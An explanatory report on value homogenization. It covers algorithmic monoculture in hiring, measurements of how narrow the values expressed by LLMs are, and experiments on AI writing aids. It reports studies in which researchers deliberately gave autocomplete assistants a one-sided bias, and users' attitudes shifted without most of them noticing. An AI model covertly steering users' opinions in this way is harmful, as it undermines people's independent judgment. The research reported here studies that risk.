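# Value homogenization: whether shared AI models make people's moral, cultural and political views more alike

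## What value homogenization means and what research on algorithmic monoculture shows

Value homogenization is a fall in the variety of moral, cultural or political values across a population. The term mostly refers to a feared effect of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use LLMs to write emails, and also to think through whether to take a job or how to deal with a parent. If many people consult a few similar models, their views might drift toward those that tend to appear in the models' answers.

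Usage of the term "value homogenization" varies. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of the values LLMs favour in everyday dilemmas, applies it to LLMs that reinforce dominant moral frameworks and marginalize others. That covers both what models express and what people come to believe, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) warns that narrowings that each look small can together erode human influence over the culture people live in.

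### The chain behind the worry

The worry is that many people rely on the same few models, that those models express a narrow range of values, and that using them pulls people toward that range.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. A single model used by everyone would do little to narrow the range of people's views if it gave a wide range of answers. A model with a narrow range of answers would also have little effect if users took its help with wording and ignored its values. A comparison of 21 models provides direct evidence that they express similar values, but even perfect agreement among models would not show that any user had changed their mind.

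*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) formally models a population whose norms evolve as people interact with AI and with one another. In the model, values fixed by the developer persistently pull people's norms together, which affects how distinct subcultures remain, even where people influence each other only weakly. This result depends on an assumption about how AI influences individuals, and how strongly it influences real people is an empirical question.

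### Uniform outputs, directional shift and loss of spread

Suppose four people rate how much grown children owe their ageing parents on a ten-point scale, and they answer 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. An LLM asked the same question a hundred times answers 7 every time. Its outputs are uniform, but that describes only the LLM, and the four people may never have read its answers.

Now suppose they do use it, and everyone's view rises by 1, to 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average moves to 6. A change in the group's average view is called a directional shift. The gaps between the four views have not changed, so the views are no more alike than before.

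Suppose instead that each person moves a quarter of the way toward the LLM's 7. The views become 3.25, 4.75, 6.25 and 7.75. The average rises to only 5.5, but the spread (how far the views differ from one another) falls by a quarter. The two people at the extremes were 6 points apart and are now 4.5 apart. Only this case is homogenization, but a study that tracked averages would measure a smaller effect here than in the first case. If the LLM's view had been 5, the same quarter-step would have reduced the spread by the same amount without changing the average, and such a study would have found no effect.

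In an experiment with 200 US adults, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that conversations with LLMs temporarily moved participants' value priorities in a common direction, but found no detectable convergence among participants.

### How a better shared algorithm can make things worse

Research on shared algorithms began outside the debate about values, mostly with hiring. Algorithmic monoculture means that many people or organisations rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from shared parts. The metaphor comes from farming, where one pathogen can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock.

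In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can observe. Each firm chooses to rank the pool using either its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those at the other firm, or an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining name on its list.

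The theorem needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Draw two rankings independently from the same source, and look only at cases where they disagree about who is best. The top name on either ranking must still be worth more, on average, than the second name on that ranking.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. (A sloppier rival more often leaves the best person in the pool.)

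When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever its rival does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The result depends on the value of a second, independent ranking. When both firms use the algorithm and its top name is a mistake, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. An independent ranking gives a candidate the algorithm overlooked another chance to be ranked first. The preference for the first position is equivalent to the condition that, at equal accuracy, the firm hiring second does better with a ranking independent of its rival's.

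This example and its numbers were invented for this report. One of three candidates is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. A human ranking puts the good candidate first, second or last with probability 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, while the algorithm's ranking does so with probability 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21. Both rankings order the two worthless candidates at random.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the good candidate only if the algorithm ranks that person last, so they hire the good candidate with probability 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. If both use independent humans, the firm that hires first gets the good candidate with probability 0.50. If it fails, it has hired a worthless candidate, and the other firm removes that name from its own list. The good candidate is then at the top of that list if they were ranked first originally (probability 0.50), or if they were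 ranked second and the removed name was above them (probability 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125). The second firm therefore succeeds with probability 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625, and the probability that one of the two firms hires the good candidate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.625 = 0.8125.

| Rankings in use | Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm at both | 0.395 | 0.79 |
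| Algorithm at one, human at the other | 0.449 with the algorithm, 0.388 with the human | 0.836 |
| Independent humans at both | 0.406 | 0.8125 |

If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets 0.395 by using the algorithm too and 0.388 by using a human. If its rival uses a human, the firm gets 0.449 with the algorithm and 0.406 with a human. The algorithm is the better choice in both cases, so both firms use it, and the result is the worst row of the table. When the algorithm's top choice is wrong, its second choice is the good candidate only about 52% of the time (0.23/0.44). A fresh human ranking identifies that candidate 62.5% of the time, despite being less accurate overall.

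The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. With these humans, sharing the algorithm stops being worse than using two humans once it ranks the good candidate last less than 18.75% of the time. The theorem shows only that some better algorithm does harm, not that every better algorithm does. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan compute for specific cases are also modest. In one example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare (the total value of the people hired) is about 4% lower under monoculture. In a case with three firms, each firm's expected value is about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with humans. They point out that losses this small would be hard to notice. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way of modelling rankings, monoculture has no effect.

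### Failing the same people

The 2021 theorem concerns harm to employers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied harm to the people being evaluated. They introduced the term outcome homogenization for cases where every decision-maker fails the same individuals or groups, and proposed that shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, make it worse.

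Their measure divides the observed rate at which all decision-makers fail the same person by the rate expected if their decisions were independent. If two firms each reject 20% of applicants independently, both should reject 4% of them (0.20 × 0.20). If the firms reject exactly the same people, both reject 20%, and the ratio is 0.20/0.04 = 5. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. Dividing by the expected rate keeps a set of systems from counting as homogeneous just because they are inaccurate.

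To test the effect of shared training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models for several prediction tasks on records about people, such as whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models for the different tasks either all learned from the same records or each learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing records generally, but not always, raised the ratio. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups.

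The results for foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks) were mixed, so products built on the same foundation model don't necessarily fail the same people. Contrary to the prediction, photo classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more than those built on a shared foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that broad training kept the shared model from learning quirks of the small photo collection. For both photographs and text, leaving the foundation model unchanged and fitting a simple classifier on top gave more homogeneous failures than retraining the whole model. But a method that left 99.92% of the text model's parameters unchanged did about the same as full retraining, so the number of shared parameters doesn't predict how homogeneous the failures will be.

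The ratio's denominator can also be too low, because it ignores differences between applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and never face rejection, while two firms independently reject 40% of the weak half. Each firm rejects 20% of applicants overall, and 8% are rejected by both, where the formula expects 4%. The ratio is 2 even though the firms share no algorithm. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar effect in language models. Much of the apparent excess agreement among 72 models on multiple-choice questions disappeared once the analysis allowed some questions to be harder than others. This correction can also hide real monoculture, because when all the models in a sample are alike, their shared mistakes look like hard questions. Claims that models agree "too much" therefore depend on how much agreement the analyst treats as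 normal.

The best field evidence has the same weakness. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. If the four decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would put that share at roughly 3%. The study's own baseline is more precise because it uses each position's actual rate, and the observed figures exceed it too. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as chance predicts.

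That contrast fits the monoculture explanation, but the invented applicants had résumés designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that any competent screener might pick up, and those differences could account for some of the excess at pymetrics. Applicants' game results also stay on file for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect applications to several employers. In a simulation with 939 of the applicants, every one got a positive recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models, so whether a person was rejected everywhere depended on where and how widely they applied.

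### How large the loss can get

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) proves a limit on the harm in a generalized version of the 2021 hiring model. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 theorem is by Jon Kleinberg.) The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium, a state in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. This ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and ranking sources, so at any equilibrium self-interested firms achieve at least half the welfare that perfect coordination would.

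The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible arrangement. It divides the people hired in the best arrangement into those whom an earlier firm would already have hired at the equilibrium and those who would still be available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium captures at least that half. Otherwise, the second group accounts for more than half, and firms could obtain that value by switching to the ranking sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching at an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least that much value.

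A guarantee of half is weak on its own, and the bound is tight, since some markets with many firms come arbitrarily close to it. But typical losses look much smaller. In the three-candidate illustration, the best arrangement is one algorithm and one human, and the ratio is 0.836/0.79, or about 1.06. The bound assumes that no candidate has negative value to a firm and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as the wrong one, regardless of where the others are ranked. If rankings violate the ordering condition badly enough, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the bound to mild violations, such as limited bias, where it loosens gradually.

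Raghavan, co-author of the 2021 theorem, has since argued that critics overstate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if a hundred candidates compete for ninety jobs, ten will be left without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Monoculture may change who misses out, but there is no general reason to expect it to change how many do. This argument depends on each candidate taking only one job, so that firms with the same list have to work their way down it. It doesn't hold where one person can be chosen many times, as in their example of film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor.

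### Where the analogy with values stops

Values are more like film awards than jobs, because one person adopting a view doesn't prevent others from adopting it. The reassurance about hiring and the 2021 theorem therefore don't carry over to values, since both depend on a hired candidate being unavailable to other firms. If both firms in the illustration could hire the same person, each would take the algorithm's top name and be right 56% of the time instead of 50%.

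Hedden and Raghavan have one result for non-exclusive choices, and it favours variety. In their model, people choose repeatedly between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees a single shared record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake, so over a long enough period society is more likely to learn which option is better. A few people with unusual tastes or a willingness to take risks can provide much of the same benefit. This is probably the closest the monoculture literature comes to an argument for preserving different ways of life, but it assumes that one option is better and that people can observe how well each turns out.

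The rest of this work relies on similar assumptions. The hiring models assume that each candidate has a true value, and most of the classification experiments have correct labels. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that hiring may lack any such "ground truth", and suggest counting rejections there instead of errors. Moral questions, such as what grown children owe their parents, have no agreed answer. Two people who take the same view from an LLM do not make a shared error just by doing so, and whether the lost disagreement was worth having is itself a question about values. None of these hiring and classification studies measured people's values, before or after contact with an algorithm.

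## How uniform the values expressed by AI models are

Researchers who study the values AI models express often compare the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. Most of these comparisons find that models' usual answers cover only part of the human range, though how small that part looks depends a lot on the measure.

### Opinion polls as a test

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans, on topics from guns to personal relationships. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers could measure how likely each option was without collecting answers one at a time. They compared each model's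 distribution of answers with those of all respondents and of 60 US groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

Most of the questions have ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should count for less than a complete reversal. The 1-Wasserstein distance captures this. It is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one option costs 1. Write W for this distance, N for the number of options (leaving out refusals) and Q for the set of questions. The alignment between two distributions D₁ and D₂ is then

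$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1}\right)$$

Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of every scale score 0. Suppose a question has four options and people split evenly between the first two. If a model always picks the first, half of its answers have to move by one step to match people's, so the distance is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The model loses points even though its answer is as popular as any other. A low score can mean that a model's answers are at the wrong point on the scale, that they vary too little, or both.

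Every one of the 60 groups in the study was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's davinci, which had learned only from internet text, scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals' opinions and 0.772 for similarity to those of very conservative people. For text-davinci-003, which had also gone through preference tuning (further training on human choices between candidate answers), the scores fell to 0.721 and 0.661, with the larger drop for very conservative people. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it exaggerated Democratic opinion by giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The models' political lean also varied by topic, and on religion even OpenAI's liberal-leaning models came closest to conservatives.

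Santurkar and colleagues then tested steering, which means prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, they tried three ways of telling the model its group: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. They kept whichever worked best. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to the group's. The improvement was usually about the same for every group, so a model still matched the same groups less well than others.

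All nine models are now obsolete, and OpinionQA covers only the United States. The multiple-choice format is a more lasting problem, because a model that picks "strongly agree" on a questionnaire may not express that view when someone asks it for help with a letter.

### Everyday requests in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It compared their choices with the open-ended answers of 21 models. The 60 prompts were ordinary requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, rather than questionnaire items.

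The analysis uses the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, two axes that summarise how values differ worldwide. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy and tolerance).

Each person saw 20 of the prompts, each with four short answers generated by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers picked the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value axis and one balanced. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. A person's score on each axis was the average of their choices. The 21 models generated their own answers to the same prompts, and an AI judge built on GPT-4o classified each answer by which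 side of the balanced one it fell on. The judge agreed with the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the axis.

In all five countries, people's scores centred near the middle of both scales and spread into all four quadrants. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English answer focused on civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer focused on free access and saving time.

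Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each axis and counting the people who scored at or above both. This method inflates the match in one respect, because it also counts people who are more secular than any model.

The main analysis also makes the mismatch look larger by leaving out the cases where people chose Llama's default answer. These ranged from 35% of choices in India to 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. When they put the default choices back in, people's scores shifted toward self-expression, although many people remained on the survival side and the traditional versus secular-rational axis stayed balanced.

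Each person's score is also based on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two axes, and once default answers were excluded, the average American had five or six choices left, divided between the axes. Averages of so few choices vary widely even among people with identical leanings, while each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts. This probably exaggerates the contrast between varied people and uniform models. The difference in position is harder to dismiss as an artifact, because only the models cluster in one corner.

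### Moral judgments across countries

On these everyday prompts, people differed far more within countries than between them. National differences show up more clearly in the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions such as cheating on taxes or getting divorced are. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini such questions in the languages the survey used in each country.

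The model's answers changed with the language, but they did not reproduce the differences between populations. Western countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances between countries within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. On bribery, tax cheating and fare-dodging, the answers were close to total condemnation in every language. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, they clustered around the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, they varied more from country to country than people's own answers did. This is direct evidence of reduced variation in outputs, but it comes from one small model of the GPT-4 generation. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) covers 20 models and found that the best ones tracked survey answers closely, but less closely for non-Western regions.

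Three AI models shared some value preferences when responding to personal dilemmas. *Growth First, Care Second?* took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between two options in each. GPT-4o had already labelled the main value behind each option, and the study grouped these labels into four broad values. It then calculated, for each pair of values, how often each model chose one over the other. With all three models, "Benevolence & Connection" won least often, and "Exploration & Growth" beat "Security & Stability".

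Models from three companies therefore lean the same way. But the study did not compare them with people, so it can't show that their choices differ from the advice people would give. Someone who writes to a forum about a friendship may be describing one that has already gone wrong, and a human adviser might also suggest moving on. Because the models had to choose between two values, the study also leaves out any advice that would have tried to serve both.

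### Default answers and the range on request

Most of these results describe a model's default answers, the ones it gives when the user says nothing about values. Models can produce a wider range on request. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. Making word choice more random did not reliably raise these figures. They rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request, without mentioning traditional or survival values. This is a simple form of negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely.

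The models could already produce the missing values but seldom did so unprompted. Their default responses probably matter more for homogenization than this ability, because a person who wants help talking to their mother is unlikely to ask for four sets of values first.

Representing a particular population's views accurately is harder than producing varied answers. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the full study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The models had to predict how the average person in each country would rate statements about six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity.

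The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail and colleagues repeated the test in local languages, with 4,666 new participants in nine countries, and the models still underestimated non-Western populations. The main survey took place online, so its respondents may be more educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. The errors show that a user who asks for a Moroccan view may get a stereotype, but they don't show which values the models express by default, because the models were describing other people's values.

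Naming a culture in the prompt reduced bias for roughly 71% to 81% of countries in a 107-country evaluation cited in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025).

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Questionnaires and value axes can only detect differences that researchers thought of in advance. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are, whatever their content. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score for two texts is near 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if they are nearly identical.

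Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Most responses from all 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time were variations on "time is a river".

Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of responses to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They built a stricter baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it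 as a thief.

These pairs already had a median similarity of about 0.7. Depending on the method for telling ideas apart, 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. In the original data, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models' answers therefore still passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs in the stricter baseline, but this effect is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

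Neither study has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time used a river, but people have been making that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of responses from crowdworkers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tried five alternative phrasings of the request on 12 topics and found that rewording raises measured diversity. The strongest phrasing, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. Under the strongest phrasings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of classifiable responses. It is less clear that the models produced more ideas, because the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3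 to 4.0, which could be chance.

All of this is weak evidence about values. A model could call time a river in every poem and still give varied moral advice.

### Where the narrow range comes from

The most common explanation is that training text over-represents Western and English-language sources. Mohammad Atari, a co-author of the moral stereotyping study, told Dolan that its results probably reflect both cultural bias in the data and the way developers make models "appropriate as chatbots". The study did not test either cause.

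Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of models offers some evidence that internet text alone does not give models a liberal, highly educated profile. The models trained only on internet text came closest to Americans who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. The text could still have given those models a Western profile, which OpinionQA cannot detect because it includes only Americans' opinions.

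The opinions expressed by OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. This roughly fits the crowdworkers whose judgments OpenAI said it used, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But AI21's tuned model still resembled the untuned ones, so preference tuning doesn't always have this effect. The companies disclosed too little about their training to treat this comparison as a controlled experiment.

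Jiang and colleagues found a way tuning might reduce variety, whatever the raters believe. During tuning, developers often score answers with reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. These scores tracked human ratings less well when people disagreed, or when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, tuning could teach the language model to stop producing the other. Jiang and colleagues did not train models to test this.

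They suggest that different companies' models resemble one another because the models share sources of data or were trained on text that other models generated. They did not test this either, and companies keep most details of their training data private.

Zhang and colleagues tested why further tuning may fail to correct the lean. They tried to move two Llama models toward each end of the two value axes, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answers. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the models barely changed because the candidates varied too little in values. Taking candidates from 21 different models did not solve the problem. The same training methods worked when the candidates were more varied. Uniform candidates can therefore keep a model's range of values narrow even if the people rating its answers want something else, though the experiment doesn't show how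 the range became narrow.

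## Whether using AI makes people's writing and views more alike

A narrow range of default answers from AI models may or may not make people's writing or views more alike. The evidence for an effect is stronger for writing, partly because AI assistants supply some of the words.

### Writing with AI suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each wrote three short English texts about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, used an autocomplete tool in which GPT-4o suggested up to ten words to continue their sentence, while the others wrote without it.

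The tool always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Indian participants often ignored these suggestions and typed what they wanted, but text from the tool still made up about 53% of their finished writing, compared with 42% for Americans.

With the tool, the average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts also became more alike within each country, so overall variety fell. To see which group moved more toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. The tool brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unassisted writing (d = 0.22) than it brought Americans' writing to Indians' (d = 0.12). The measure d is a difference divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

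A program trained to guess a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without AI and 83.5% of the time on texts written with it. On the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

The subjects people chose changed much less than the way they wrote about them. Indians who used the tool still preferred their own festival, and almost the same share chose Christmas with the tool (five of 36) as without it (three of 24). But unassisted texts about Diwali often described worship and other rituals, while assisted ones tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit many other festivals.

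The study is small, and its significance tests overstate the certainty of the similarity results because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts from the same 118 people as independent. It also didn't test whether anyone kept writing this way after the suggestions stopped.

### Uniform style and varied ideas

Much larger collections of text show a similar narrowing of style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) analysed more than 880,000 texts, including about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts dating from 2018 onward. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's language and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month.

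After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downward in all three collections. The timing alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Abstracts were already becoming more uniform before the release, and in the news articles the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict later changes in variance. (It did for the stories and the abstracts.)

A controlled test by Sourati and colleagues gives better evidence. They had three LLMs polish or rephrase 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. They report significant falls of 21% to 50% in the variance of writing complexity. Variance is based on squared distances, so the typical distance from the average fell by roughly 11% to 29%. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts and variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

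The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning. The embedding similarity between original and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This measure is coarse because texts on the same topic score fairly high anyway, but the published examples also keep the original content. For example, every version of one story is about a prisoner strapped to a chair, though the verbs differ.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found the same split in 61,565 code submissions to online contests. After ChatGPT's release, the literal code grew more alike, while the approaches to solving the problems stayed about as varied. Burtch interprets this as people specifying what they care about and leaving the rest to the model, so that only the delegated choices converge. If that holds for prose too, the values in a text are least likely to converge when its writer already knows what they want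 to say. Contests, unlike most emails, also reward people for being different.

Uniform style can still mislead readers about what writers think. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their texts, then applied them to AI-polished versions. Guesses about party affiliation became less accurate and shifted toward "Democrat", even for Republican authors. The polished texts also looked like the work of older people with stronger moral concerns. The authors' politics had not changed, since LLMs rewrote the texts afterwards without their involvement. Someone judging public opinion from such texts would think the population was more uniform and more liberal than it is.

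### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

An assistant can also change what its user thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a later attitude survey leaned the same way.

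Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several from the 2023 team, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, one received autocomplete suggestions favouring the tests, and one read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group was nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote alone. The suggestions also had more effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

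About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested text, and their attitudes shifted too. They had still seen the suggestions while working out what to write. It isn't clear from the experiments why attitudes shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or the AI's arguments may have been the easiest to recall.

The second experiment measured 1,097 people's attitudes weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved toward the side the assistant favoured, but the control group's did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others straight afterwards. Most people hadn't noticed a bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters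 of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

In both the 2023 and the 2026 studies, the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, a co-author of both, calling explicitly built-in bias "a very plausible scenario". But the half-point shift is an estimate of what a one-sided assistant can do, and ordinary models may do much less. The estimate also measures only a directional shift. Such a shift can still matter politically, and Naaman told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

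### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

Rahman and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing value homogenization itself. They used commercial models instructed to stay neutral, asked about values instead of a single issue, and measured spread as well as averages.

Each of the 200 participants wrote advice for the people in three real dilemmas from Reddit and then filled in a values questionnaire. In one dilemma, the poster was considering a better-paid job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old carer was thinking of leaving a family in financial trouble.

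AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The models were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values or make recommendations. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma.

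The questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, groups values under four headings:

- **Openness to change (OC):** independence, novelty and pleasure.
- **Self-enhancement (SE):** achievement and power.
- **Conservation (CO):** security, tradition and conformity.
- **Self-transcendence (ST):** concern for other people and the wider world.

Participants rated how much they resembled various described people, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating, since someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated how far the person favoured personal over social values, weighting each heading by its number of questions:

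$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

All the groups began with a slightly more social than personal focus. After the conversations, personal focus rose relative to the control group by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of this came from self-enhancement, the weight participants gave to achievement and power, as their raw ratings of concern for others barely fell.

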